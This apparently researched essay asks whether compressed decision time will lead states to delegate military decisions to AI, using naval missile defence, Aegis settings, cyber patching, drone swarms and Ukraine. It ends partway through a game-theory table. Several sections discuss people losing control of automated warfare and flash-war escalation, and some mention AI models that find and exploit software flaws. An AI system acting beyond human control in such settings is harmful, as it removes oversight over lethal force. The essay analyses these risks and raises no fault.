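# Compressed decision time and the deliberate delegation of military decisions to AI

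## The argument from speed and the terms it uses

Armed forces have used machines to find, track and hit targets for decades, and some of those machines can fire without a person approving the shot. With progress in artificial intelligence (AI), machines could take a wider range of military decisions, from intercepting a single missile to planning an operation. Defence writers often argue that states will hand over such decisions on purpose, because they expect rivals to act faster than people can decide. Some writers take this argument as a reason to adopt military AI quickly, while others accept most of its steps and read it as a warning.

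### A missile one mile out

US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2024) announced that the American destroyer USS Gravely had shot down an anti-ship cruise missile that Houthi forces in Yemen fired toward the Red Sea on 30 January 2024. The missile had come within about a mile of the ship. *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* (Lendon) reports an estimate by Carl Schuster, a former US Navy captain, that the missile was flying at about 600 miles an hour and was some four seconds from impact when the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it with a burst of two or three seconds. These figures are rough, since a missile at that speed takes six seconds to cover a mile. Either way, once the missile was that close, nobody had time to study a screen, assess the contact and give an order.

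The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, is a ship's last line of defence. According to the U.S. Navy, it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a target on its own, then assess whether it has made the kill. The Navy's longer-range missiles engage at eight miles or more, which at the same speed would have left about 48 seconds. In Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), a senior defence official confirmed that the ship had used the Phalanx but declined to say why. Lendon does not report which mode the gun was in or whether an officer approved the burst. The episode shows why navies want an automatic mode, but it does not prove that a machine made the decision that night.

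Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that countries have had such modes in their air and missile defences since at least the 1980s. Once people switch the mode on, the machine detects incoming threats and shoots them down. Militaries have seldom used these modes in combat, and there have been accidents, including incidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air defence system hit friendly forces.

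### The argument in six steps

The gun on the Gravely covers a few seconds and a small patch of sea. The argument from speed extends the same reasoning to war in general:

1. AI shortens the time that a force needs to detect something, interpret it, decide and act.
2. In combat, the side that completes this cycle faster gains an advantage.
3. A person who must approve each action slows the cycle.
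4. A rival may take that person out of its own cycle.
5. Each side therefore has a reason to take its own people out, even if it would prefer to keep them.
6. Once enough forces have done so for enough decisions, people lose control of the fighting, and they lose it through decisions that they took deliberately.

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence who did much to bring AI into the American military, asked a question that Scharre repeats to 80,000 Hours: how should the United States respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster? Work grants that the machine may decide worse than a person, so speed has to matter more than the lost quality, and that depends on the fight. A mediocre decision in two seconds beats an excellent one in ten against a cruise missile, but in a standoff between two fleets the slower, excellent decision may be better.

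The steps in the argument need different kinds of support. Hardly anyone disputes that computers shorten parts of the cycle, or that a person takes time. The claim that the faster side gains is a generalisation about war, and Scharre qualifies it by saying that in most tactical revolutions, finding the best way to use a technology has mattered more than having it first or having the best version. The claim about the rival concerns what a government expects, and the government can act on that expectation even if it turns out to be false.

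The argument's largest gap is between having a reason to remove people from decisions and losing control of a war. A government can have a reason to delegate and still decline because it distrusts the machine or fears an accident. A military that delegates thousands of decisions to fire may also still direct the campaign. If the Gravely's gun fired by itself, the captain could still have turned the ship or switched the gun off, and the US government could still have decided what to do about the Houthis. Defenders of the conclusion have to show how a large number of small delegations would add up to leaders losing control of the war.

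### Terms

The cycle in the argument is commonly called the OODA loop, for observe, orient, decide and act. Each side tries to complete its loop before the other, so that the opponent is always reacting to a situation that has already changed. The decision window is the time left to choose after detection and processing, before it is too late to act. Faster sensors and computers can lengthen this window by giving earlier warning, while faster weapons shorten it.

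Delegation means giving a machine the authority to take an action without a person approving that action. A program that sorts satellite images for an analyst automates work but has no such authority. Pre-delegation means granting in advance the authority to use force under stated conditions. The recipient can be a human officer or a machine, and the practice is older than AI.

A person is in the loop if they must approve each action, on the loop if they can veto it, and out of the loop if nobody can step in before it happens. These positions depend on time as well as equipment. An officer with a stop button may have time to veto an attack on a slow aircraft but not an attack on a missile a mile away.

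Strategic stability is a condition in which no side feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. Between nuclear powers, it depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. A government that trusts its second-strike capability can wait for better information before acting.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its operators did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system, though authors differ on where it begins. In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre is concerned with control over a whole war. People might still choose whether to start a conflict, yet lose the ability to control its escalation or to end it when they want. This could happen without misalignment, because every system on both sides could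 do what its operators asked, but at a pace they cannot follow.

### From Boyd to the battlefield singularity

The OODA loop comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. *AI is Shaping the Future of War* (Husain, 2021) describes it as small loops inside larger ones, with the output of one feeding the next. When Boyd died, General Charles Krulak, the commandant of the Marine Corps, called him an architect of the victory in the 1991 Gulf War. The ambition to make decisions faster than an opponent therefore did not originate with AI. Advocates of network-centric warfare, an earlier plan to link sensors and weapons through shared networks, also promised to get inside the enemy's loop. Smith, in *Network-Centric Warfare*, objected that descriptions of the technology left its purpose unclear.

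AI added the prospect of a loop with almost no people in it. John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who had commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain, the founder and chief executive of the AI company SparkCognition, called this prospect hyperwar in "On Hyperwar", a July 2017 article in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. In the Second World War, the word had suggested a global war with many theatres at once. "On Hyperwar", as quoted by American Security Project, uses it to mean "a type of conflict where human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the loop, which makes responses near-instantaneous.

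In *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting to the reality*, an extract from a later book, Husain and Allen keep the definition and give the reasoning behind it. People can make only so many decisions before they need rest, and they make mistakes when tired. Software does not tire, and a force can copy it onto cheap hardware any number of times. Machines could therefore bring many sensors and weapons together at one point, strike, and disperse before the enemy reinforces, which would allow a small force to beat a larger one. Much of the claimed advantage comes from making thousands of decisions at the same time. Even a person who reacts quickly would hold up such a force, because there are too many decisions to approve.

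Husain was more cautious about removing people from decisions than the definition suggests. In a 2017 interview with C4ISRNET, he spoke of shrinking the cycle "to nothingness", which would make it almost impossible to keep people in the loop in most places. But he thought a person might still have to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict, and he left the choice to start hostilities with people. He said that too little human control too soon would compromise transparency and safety, but that too much would leave a force to "suffer at the hands of tight enemy OODA loops".

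Husain also had a commercial interest. SparkCognition has worked on autonomous piloting, and SparkCognition Press published the book on hyperwar. This does not make the forecast wrong, but Husain's assurance in 2021 that AI "eventually wins", and his question why the United States was not moving faster to embrace the inevitable, need support from people without a commercial interest. Allen also served on the company's board of directors, as disclosed in *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world*, his 2018 report with Darrell West for the Brookings Institution. His case was strategic. According to *AI Will Change War*, the summary of a joint talk (Allen and Husain, 2021), Allen argued that rapid American movement through the loop would force opponents to close their own loop to zero and lead to "a moral collapse". Allen treated this pressure on the rival as the goal, whereas in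 the six-step argument it is the start of a trap for both sides.

Some professional military writing also treats the idea as settled fact. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, an article published by Marine Corps University, calls the compression of the loop "inevitable and necessary".

A parallel discussion had begun in China before "On Hyperwar" appeared. In *Battlefield Singularity*, a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Kania (2017) drew on Chinese-language sources to report that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) anticipated a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which the human mind can no longer keep pace with combat. Kania's passage on the idea cites one article, published in March 2016 by Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Army Command College. In the translation Scharre gives, the human brain at that point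 "must give up most of the decision-making power" to intelligent machines. Also in March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and Kania describes how the match set off high-level seminars in the PLA.

On Kania's reading, commanders would move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", keeping ultimate authority without taking part in each decision. This is a milder outcome than the word "singularity" suggests. She also warned against assuming that everyone in the PLA holds the same view, and she found no formal PLA strategy for AI. The NZ Herald reported that she acknowledged much of her research was speculative.

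Chinese command culture could either encourage or discourage delegation to AI. PLA commanders tend to centralise authority and distrust subordinates, sometimes to the point of skipping echelons to direct individual units. They might welcome machines as a way around subordinates they distrust, or they might equally refuse to delegate authority to machines for fear of losing control.

Kania reports that PLA researchers had closely studied the Pentagon's plans, including Deep Green, a project by the US defence research agency DARPA that aimed to "keep the enemy firmly inside our decision cycle". American analysts then read the Chinese articles as evidence of what China might do. Each side based its expectations of the other partly on the other's speculation, and neither had yet used these systems in combat.

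Scharre, who wrote the preface to Kania's report, treats hyperwar and the singularity as similar developments in his book. He expects militaries to cede decisions little by little over decades, and judges the outcome unlikely in the near or even the middle term. CNAS's *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024) sounds more certain, describing war at machine speed and beyond human control as the likely "end state" of the competition. The two judgements are compatible, since an outcome that is unlikely soon can still be likely eventually. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre again said the change could take several decades, and compared the people in such a war to a coach on the sidelines, who can change the guidance but cannot intervene in real time. He particularly fears a flash war, in which automated systems react to each other and escalate before people can intervene. CNAS's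 *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), the think tank's notice of the interview, describes the world as "hurtling toward" the singularity, which is much more urgent than Scharre's own account of the timing.

### Deciding fast and fielding fast

Writers on military AI use the word "speed" for two things. Speed of decision is how quickly a force gets from detection to action in combat, measured in seconds or minutes. Speed of fielding is how quickly a force develops new AI, buys it and puts it into service, measured in months or years.

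A force can have either without the other. The Phalanx dates from 1980 and reacts in seconds. Husain's example of the Turkish TB2 drone illustrates the opposite case. Azerbaijan used TB2s and loitering munitions to destroy Armenian air defences, armour and infantry. Husain notes that at least one TB2 was being built each week, at a tenth or less of the cost of comparable American drones. But remote pilots controlled the TB2s, possibly from as far away as Turkey. The example is therefore good evidence for the value of cheap hardware, quickly built and used in a new way, but poor evidence that the side without human decisions wins.

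Allen and Husain conflate adopting AI quickly with making decisions quickly when they urge the United States to adopt these technologies early "to gain the advantage of speed" and warn that a country that lags will decide more slowly than its opponent. The warning holds only if the technology speeds up decisions to act and the force then lets it act. An army could quickly field AI for maintenance or translation and still leave every decision to fire with a person. Readers of the American military's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 also have to ask which kind of speed it means.

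A government could reduce the danger of a rush to field with more testing, since the rush produces systems that nobody has tested enough. More testing would not solve the problem with a race to decide, which could produce thoroughly tested systems that still leave people no time to take part in decisions.

It also changes how useful reports about a rival are. In CNAS's *How AI is changing warfare* (2024), the analyst Jacob Stokes said that none of the PLA's lethal power then appeared to have meaningful AI-enabled autonomy. *China's AI Arsenal* (March 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines a rapid Chinese push to integrate AI into the armed forces. An American planner can learn from this that China wants to field AI quickly. It doesn't establish whether Chinese commanders would let a machine fire without approval, which the argument from speed depends on.

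The claim that people would lose control by decision raises the question of whether anyone would really choose the loss. A government that removes a human veto, knowing what it gives up, has chosen to trade oversight for speed. If its systems then behave in ways nobody intended, misalignment is also involved. But if Scharre is right that the change is gradual, there may be no single moment when anyone weighs the whole trade.

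Cases of delegation also differ in how easily people could undo them. A crew can switch off a gun's automatic mode when the threat has passed. But if two rival states have both built their forces and plans around machine speed, a state that puts people back in the loop risks being the slower side.

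## When a human decision is too slow

People are too slow for some military decisions and have plenty of time for others. The last shot at the missile in the Red Sea had to be fired within seconds, while the American government could take days to decide how to respond to the Houthis. The share of wartime decisions that machines would have to make depends on how many must be made within seconds.

### The time budget

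The decision window is what remains of a threat's travel time after three deductions:

decision window = travel time − detection time − processing time − response time

Travel time starts when the threat first comes within view of a sensor. A radar then needs a few sweeps to distinguish a missile from a wave, and a computer has to calculate the missile's course and compare it with those of known aircraft. An interceptor also needs time to leave the ship and reach the target. The remaining time is available for a human decision.

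If a person can decide in the time that remains, a force that delegates the decision does so for convenience or advantage. It has to delegate only when a person would need longer and the commander insists on that particular response. The commander could instead seek earlier warning, keep the ship out of range, or accept a risk of being hit.

If a warship's radar is 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres, the curve of the sea hides the missile from the radar until it is about 28 km away. That distance in kilometres is 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres, or 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24). The factor of 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radar waves in ordinary air. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, somewhat below the speed of sound, covers the distance in about 92 seconds, and one flying at 850 metres per second covers it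 in about 32.

To estimate the decision window, suppose that detection and processing take a total of 10 seconds, that the interceptor averages 800 metres per second, and that the captain wants to destroy the missile at least 2 km from the ship. The interceptor needs 2.5 seconds to fly those 2 km, and the time the missile would take to cover them is also unavailable for the decision. That leaves about 73 seconds to decide against the slow missile and 18 against the fast one. If the captain also wants time for a second shot, and needs 5 seconds to see whether the first has missed, the first interception has to happen about 4 km from the ship for the slow missile and 8 km for the fast one.

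| Illustrative time budget | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time from horizon to ship | 92 s | 32 s |
| Decision window with time for one shot | 73 s | 18 s |
| Decision window with time for a second shot | 63 s | 2 s |

The fast missile is less than three times as fast as the slow one, but if the ship leaves time for a second shot, the crew has only about a thirtieth as long to decide. This is because detection and processing take as long as before, and the ship has to start shooting when the missile is farther away. A moderate increase in the attacker's speed can therefore reduce a crew's time to think from a minute to almost nothing.

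In practice, the time available for a decision varies with the range at which radar begins to track a target. An article published by CIMSEC, a forum for writing on naval affairs, compares these ranges for the main radar of American destroyers in 20 live-fire exercises. Temperature, humidity, wind and the state of the sea strongly affect how radar waves travel, so a crew cannot count on the full distance that geometry allows.

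Navies can also gain time by putting the radar on an aircraft. At 3,000 metres, the same formula gives a horizon of about 235 km, and the travel time grows to 13 minutes for the slow missile and more than four and a half for the fast one. The ship benefits only if the aircraft's data reach it quickly and its interceptors can use them. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, describes an early version of this problem. Radar gave Britain earlier warning of German bombers in 1940, but the warning was useful only after headquarters staff had filtered and plotted the reports and passed them to the squadrons.

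### How Aegis and Phalanx fire automatically

The Phalanx gun leaves the least time of all for a decision. It reaches only a couple of miles, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*, while many supersonic anti-ship missiles fly at half a mile to a mile per second. Such a missile crosses the gun's range in two to four seconds. Even the slow missile in the example would take only about eleven, and the gun has to hit it well before then.

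Navies asked for weapons like this after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying, Soviet-supplied missiles in 1967. In manual mode, the gun's computer picks out a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires. In automatic mode, the computer also does the firing, and the operator can override it to stop. The magazine also limits how long the gun can fire. According to the U.S. Navy, the gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and holds 1,550 rounds. That is enough for about 20 seconds of firing, or seven to ten bursts as long as the one from the Gravely.

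Aegis, the combat system on more than eighty American warships, covers longer ranges and gives the crew more choices. It links a ship's radar to its missiles and other weapons, and the radar can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, and in *Army of None*, his 2018 book on autonomous weapons, he describes four settings:

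- **Manual:** people carry out each engagement directly.
- **Semi-Auto:** the computer does part of the work of aiming, and a person takes the decision to fire.
- **Auto SM:** the computer does more of the work, but a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship.
- **Auto-Special:** the computer fires at any threat that meets set conditions unless a person stops it.

Only Auto-Special puts the crew on the loop. The crew can combine the settings, so they might use Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which arrive with little warning, and keep a person in the loop against aircraft.

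The Navy calls the instructions behind these settings doctrine statements. Months before a deployment, a board of officers and senior sailors drafts them from the expected missions and the intelligence on the region, so a ship facing Chinese missiles in the Pacific may carry different rules from one facing Iranian missiles in the Gulf. The captain approves the statements, and on arrival the crew tests them with the weapons disabled to see whether any local traffic would set them off. Only the captain, or an officer the captain has authorized in writing, may activate them. For the Army's Patriot batteries in 2003, by contrast, designers had written the rules years earlier, and the crews could choose only among a handful of modes.

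Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the training centre, told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, as long as he had it tested and ready to activate in seconds. He thought manual control worked well against one or two threats. But a ship's watch is only ten or twelve people, and they may be directing fighters, launching helicopters and fighting patrol boats while cruise missiles arrive from several directions. For that case he would prepare a package of doctrine statements that a single button activates.

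The crew has two ways to stop the system. The Fire Inhibit Switch cuts the voltage to the launchers, so no weapon can fire until an officer turns its key. After a launch, the crew can order the missile to destroy itself. In the exercise that Scharre watched, the officer turned the key only for the shot and turned it back immediately afterward, even in Auto-Special.

Scharre's visit also gives a rough measure of how long people take. A crew working manually identified a simulated target, decided and fired in well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time to fire by more than half, and Auto-Special took only a few seconds. Under the illustrative time budget, the manual crew would fire in time to meet the slow missile. They might need Semi-Auto for the fast one, and they would need Auto-Special if they also wanted a second shot at it.

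These conditions were favourable, however, because the sailors expected the targets, faced them one at a time, and did not have to work out whether any was an airliner. Answering that question can take up most of the decision time, and a crew under pressure can get it wrong, as the crew of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes did when they shot down an Iranian passenger jet in 1988.

A person who supervises an automatic mode has what *Meaning-less Human Control* calls a "time-restricted veto". The study quotes Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who say that the supervisor can always abort the attack. But a Phalanx engagement lasts two to four seconds, so the supervisor has hardly any chance to form a reason to abort. The useful human decisions about the Phalanx come earlier, when somebody decides whether to switch on the automatic mode,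 where, and for how long.

Official language can hide this shift. In 2014, Lord Astor of Hever told the British Parliament that people authorised every release of weapons in British operations, including those by Phalanx. If a ship uses the automatic mode, this is true only if switching it on counts as authorising each burst that follows. The American rules are more explicit about decisions made in advance. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean approving every shot. The 2023 text requires testing to show that a weapon will complete its engagements within a period and area that match the commander's intentions. In an annotated copy, Scharre (2023) points out that the Pentagon had softened the standard of proof from measures that "ensure" this to measures that "provide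 sufficient confidence".

*Meaning-less Human Control* cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defence systems. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, found in 2020 that two such systems, Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, seemed to stay within meaningful human control. It reasoned that they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions rather than people, and let a person override them. The argument from speed is strongest for such systems, but few other military decisions share all these features.

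### Cyber attacks, swarms and campaigns

Cyber attacks arrive almost instantly, so defenders depend on preparing beforehand. One important period begins when somebody discloses a software flaw. Attackers then write code to exploit it, and defenders install a correction, or patch. The Zero Day Clock, a tracker maintained by a coalition of cybersecurity researchers, measures the mean time from disclosure to the first observed exploit. According to a contributor's 2026 summary in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, the mean fell to a year around 2021 and a month in 2025, then fell below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projected a mean of one hour for later in 2026 and one minute by 2028.

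The two projections deserve less weight than the observed figures because they extend a short and very steep series. The mean leaves out flaws that nobody has exploited, and it doesn't show how soon an attack will reach a particular network. Still, a change from a year to a day matters for anyone who planned to install patches monthly.

Suppose a person takes ten minutes to review a patch. The review uses less than 1 percent of a one-day window and a sixth of a one-hour window, but takes ten times as long as a one-minute window. At the 2026 figure, therefore, approval seldom makes a defender late. Testing the patch and installing it on thousands of machines usually takes far longer, and an organisation can speed up both while a person still approves the result. If the projection for 2028 came true, the defender would have to authorise software in advance to install some patches or disconnect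 the vulnerable machine.

Both attackers and defenders can use AI in this race. According to Anthropic, as the contributor relates it, the company's Mythos preview model can find unknown flaws and exploit them with little or no human input. Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws first. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep system found an unknown flaw in the widely used database SQLite before any human defender had, and Anthropic reported in early 2026 that its Claude model had identified more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. A defender who finds a flaw first can start fixing it before attackers begin to work on it, much as radar on an aircraft gains time by detecting a threat earlier.

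Mistakes also do less harm in some cyber decisions than in a missile engagement. An administrator can reconnect a computer that software isolated by mistake, although the interruption may do harm if the computer runs a hospital or a power station. The contributor to The Cipher Brief therefore wants rules that distinguish reversible actions, such as patching an isolated system, from irreversible ones, such as a lethal strike. The American directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to cyber capabilities, so its requirement of human judgment does not limit how far the military may automate them.

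The problem with drone swarms is more their number than the reaction time they allow. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre expects massive swarms to overwhelm people's ability to respond and defenders to adopt more autonomy in response. He gives no timings, but an illustrative calculation shows how this could happen. Drones flying at 40 metres per second take 100 seconds to cover 4 km. If detection, processing and response take 20 seconds, 80 remain. An operator who needs 5 seconds for each drone can deal with 16 in that time. Against 100 drones, the defender needs at least seven operators, even if they divide the drones perfectly between them.

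A defence can approve targets one by one only if the number of targets times the seconds per decision does not exceed the number of operators times the seconds available. Adding operators or detecting targets earlier helps up to a point. The commander can also approve a group of targets at once, for example every drone that crosses a certain line in the next two minutes. A person then still decides to fire, but no longer looks at each target. Little is lost if the sky contains only hostile drones, but if friendly drones or civilian aircraft are also present, the commander has delegated the hardest part of the decision, telling them apart, to the machine.

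Physical limits rarely set the deadline for planned strikes. A bridge or a headquarters building will still be there tomorrow, so staff can spend hours examining the evidence for attacking it. A mobile launcher that may drive off in ten minutes leaves less time, though usually enough for a trained team to decide. Commanders can shorten these windows by demanding more targets a day than their staff can examine. The staff then feel the same time pressure as a gun crew, but their commanders could remove it with another order.

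Campaigns are slower still. According to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, a blockade is China's most likely strategy against Taiwan, and the United States would be unlikely to respond with fully autonomous weapons. Senior policymakers would worry about escalation and about AI models whose reasoning they cannot inspect, and would probably limit such systems to tasks like collecting intelligence or laying smart mines. They would gain little by deciding in seconds in a contest that lasts weeks, and a bad decision could do great harm.

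### Whether the faster side wins

A contributor to The Cipher Brief argues for delegation because a person at the deciding step delays the whole cycle, and a fully automated opponent would be faster by orders of magnitude. The argument covers only a limited class of decisions, those in which the difference in speed between attack and defence determines the outcome. The contributor still wants people to make most decisions in planning, intelligence, logistics and personnel, because judgment and accountability matter more there than tempo.

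Officers responsible for missile defence systems reason in the same way. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that with current missile speeds and reaction times "there's no other answer other than to leverage artificial intelligence". The time available supports his claim for the final seconds of an engagement. A local advantage could also grow, because a fleet that loses its air defences in the first ten minutes of a battle may have no later decisions to make. Advocates of delegation therefore need only show that some fast engagements are important enough to settle what follows.

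The political scientist Jon Lindsay disputes the larger promise of war at machine speed. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* he writes that it has stayed ten years away for decades, "and it always will be". Drawing on the economics of AI, a subject he has also written about with the economist Avi Goldfarb, he argues that machine learning makes prediction easier. Prediction here broadly means filling in missing information, such as identifying an object in an image. A decision also needs data to predict from and judgment about what is worth doing. He argues that these become more valuable as prediction gets easier, and that they come from organisations that collect records, settle disputes and agree on aims.

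Businesses can often supply these things, because laws, standards and repeated transactions make their world fairly regular. Wars are rare, and enemies deceive each other and change their methods. Armies disagree internally about strategy, and governments disagree about what a war is for. Lindsay lists conditions under which machine learning does well, such as clear goals, plentiful examples and a task that does not change quickly, and finds that combat seldom meets them. He adds, against advocates, that if AI does speed up war, conditions will change faster, which will make it harder for the systems to keep working.

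His main historical case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1980s American project to shoot down ballistic missiles with automated weapons, some of them in space. Its planners also argued that people would be too slow. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel because he thought nobody could write reliable software for the task. Programmers would have to guess the characteristics of enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of the attack. Nobody could test the system realistically before it had to work. Parnas noted that military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and that the Navy had sent programmers to its ships by helicopter. A missile war would last only 30 to 90 minutes, so the time pressure that made automation seem necessary would also have kept people from repairing the software.

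The sceptics' objections concern what wins a war as well as engineering. Lindsay grants that automated forces may do well in set-piece battles. But he sees war as a test of how much each side will suffer for its aims, and an opponent can learn little about that from a force of robots. An enemy who cannot beat the machines may avoid them by attacking civilians, moving the fighting elsewhere or prolonging it until the toll mounts. A fast victory in battle could then lead to a longer war. Lindsay presents this as speculation with some support from American drone campaigns, but those campaigns involved human pilots and much weaker opponents.

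Lindsay names logistics as one of the most promising fields for military AI, since supply work follows routines and resembles civilian business. But planning a convoy in a second does not make the trucks drive faster. If commanders in a ten-day operation cut their total deciding time from six hours to six minutes, they finish about 2.5 percent sooner. Faster decisions shorten an operation noticeably only where deciding takes up a large part of it, as in missile defence.

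Part of Lindsay's essay, written soon after the release of ChatGPT, is out of date. He described the AI of the time as automated prediction that covers only part of a decision. AI systems now carry out a whole chain of actions when they find a flaw, write an exploit and use it, and cyberattacks are moving toward machine speed. His explanation holds up better than his forecast, because cyberattacks meet most of the conditions on his list: software is digital, an exploit either works or fails, and an attacker can try again many times. Air defence also meets many of them, since missiles follow physical laws and crews can rehearse on test ranges.

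The two sides disagree less about whether speed matters in the seconds before impact than about how much those seconds affect the wider war. No war has yet been fought between a force that had removed people from its decisions and one that had kept them. The evidence so far supports the narrow claim that speed decides certain engagements, mostly defensive ones against fast weapons. The broader claim, that the side with the faster decision cycle wins the war, assumes that enough of those engagements add up to victory, and Lindsay has given good reasons to doubt that assumption.

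### Jammed radio links in Ukraine

Enemy jamming has pushed both sides in the war in Ukraine toward autonomy. Many drones there depend on a radio link to a pilot, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says most such systems become "scrap that falls out of the sky" or drift off course once they lose it. Distance, hills and the curve of the Earth can also break the link. This problem has little to do with decision time. Even if the pilot has a minute to choose a target and chooses well, a drone that has lost its link can't receive the instructions.

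Engineers have responded by moving functions onto the drone itself. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that automatic target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine. It believes nobody has fielded a drone that can take a goal and then plan its route, navigate without satellites, find its target and choose how to strike. Russia has come closest with the V2U, which CSIS calls fully autonomous and Russian developers keep revising. According to the Belfer Center analysis, better defences against drones will probably make fully autonomous weapons more urgent by reducing the value of cheap drones that still rely on people, but optimists often underestimate how hard such weapons are to build and use.

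How much authority passes to the drone depends on when it loses its link to the pilot. If the pilot has already chosen a tank and the software only follows it for the last few hundred metres, a person has approved the strike and the machine completes it. If the link fails earlier and the drone searches for a tank by itself, its owner has delegated the choice of target. In both cases the drone acts alone because the link failed, not because the pilot was too slow.

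Jamming and lack of time need different remedies. A link that the enemy cannot jam, such as a fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind the drone, restores the pilot's control without making anyone decide faster, but it would not help a gun crew with three seconds to live. The spread of autonomous drones in Ukraine is therefore weak evidence that human decisions are too slow, though it shows that armies will delegate decisions when a weapon would not work otherwise. Jamming also prevents a person on the loop from sending a veto to a drone that has lost contact.

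### Which decisions outrun people

The table compares the decisions discussed above. The figures for ship missiles and the swarm come from the illustrative calculations, and a different ship, sensor or crew would change them.

| Decision | Time available | Can a person decide in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Firing a close-in gun at a supersonic missile | 2 to 4 seconds across the gun's whole range | No. People decide beforehand whether to switch on the automatic mode. |
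| Intercepting one supersonic sea-skimming missile | About 18 seconds, or 2 with a second shot in reserve | Perhaps for a single shot, with computer help. Not with a second shot in reserve. |
| Intercepting one subsonic sea-skimming missile | About 73 seconds, or 63 with a second shot in reserve | Yes, if the crew is alert and the target is easy to identify. |
| Engaging 100 drones one by one | 80 seconds in all, or 0.8 seconds each for a single operator | No for one operator. Yes with more operators or approval by group. |
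| Approving a patch for a disclosed software flaw | About a day on average in 2026 | Yes. A projected window of one minute would rule it out. |
| Guiding a drone through jamming | Often ample | There is time, but the pilot's instructions do not arrive. |
| Striking a mobile launcher | Often minutes | Usually, with a trained team. |
| Striking a fixed target | Hours or days, unless commanders demand a faster pace | Yes. |
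| Responding to a blockade or directing a campaign | Days to months | Yes. |

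## Why a faster rival pushes each side to delegate

A gun crew facing a supersonic missile has reason to delegate the shot to a machine whatever other navies do, because the missile's speed limits the time to respond. For many other decisions, people have enough time until an opponent starts using machines to make the same decisions. A state's reason to delegate then depends on whether it thinks its rival has already done so or is about to.

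### Work's question and Schelling's burglar

In March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, put his question about competitors who "go to Terminators" more soberly. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) quotes him as saying that the United States would not give a machine lethal authority, and would delegate only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he added that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how to compete. Altmann and Sauer, who favour a ban on autonomous weapons, take him to mean that the race for speed will inevitably end in machines with lethal authority. The words they quote are less definite, and Work also said that the Pentagon had not fully figured out its answer.

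Work's other remarks do not describe a plan to remove people either. In May 2016, he presented the Pentagon's technology strategy as a way to team people with machines, with computers helping people make better decisions (Defense One, *DOD's Third Offset Strategy*, 2016). Aaron Boyd's *Pentagon Doesn't Want Real Artificial Intelligence In War, Former Official Says* (2018) reported him as saying that the military wanted narrow AI systems and not "Terminators". In a conversation with Scharre published by CNAS (2020), he said that operators have to trust a machine before they delegate to it, and that this was one of the things holding the military back. Work wanted to keep people in charge but worried that a rival's choice would make doing so too great a disadvantage.

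The economist Thomas Schelling (1958) analysed this kind of fear in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND Corporation paper that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). In his example, a man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Between nuclear powers, if striking first brings an advantage, the fear of an attack becomes a motive for attacking, even when both governments would rather avoid war.

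Delegation is less drastic than a surprise attack, since changing the rules for firing is not itself an attack. But the motive can be the same. Each state may delegate because it expects the other to, even if neither wants a war fought at machine speed.

### A game between two states

In a simple game, two states each choose between keeping oversight, so that a person approves each action, and delegating. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, has studied autonomous weapons through two characteristics, which GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises as the potential for more speed and for less human control. In the game, g is what a state gains by being faster than a rival that keeps oversight, and c is the expected harm from the accidents that come with less control. A state that keeps oversight against a delegating rival loses l. If both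 delegate, neither gains a speed advantage, but each still bears c.

With g = 3 and l = 5, in arbitrary units, each state faces these results:

| What the two states do | Result for a state | c = 2 | c = 4 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep oversight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It delegates, the rival does not | g − c | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| It keeps oversight, the rival delegates | −l | −5 | −5 | −5 |
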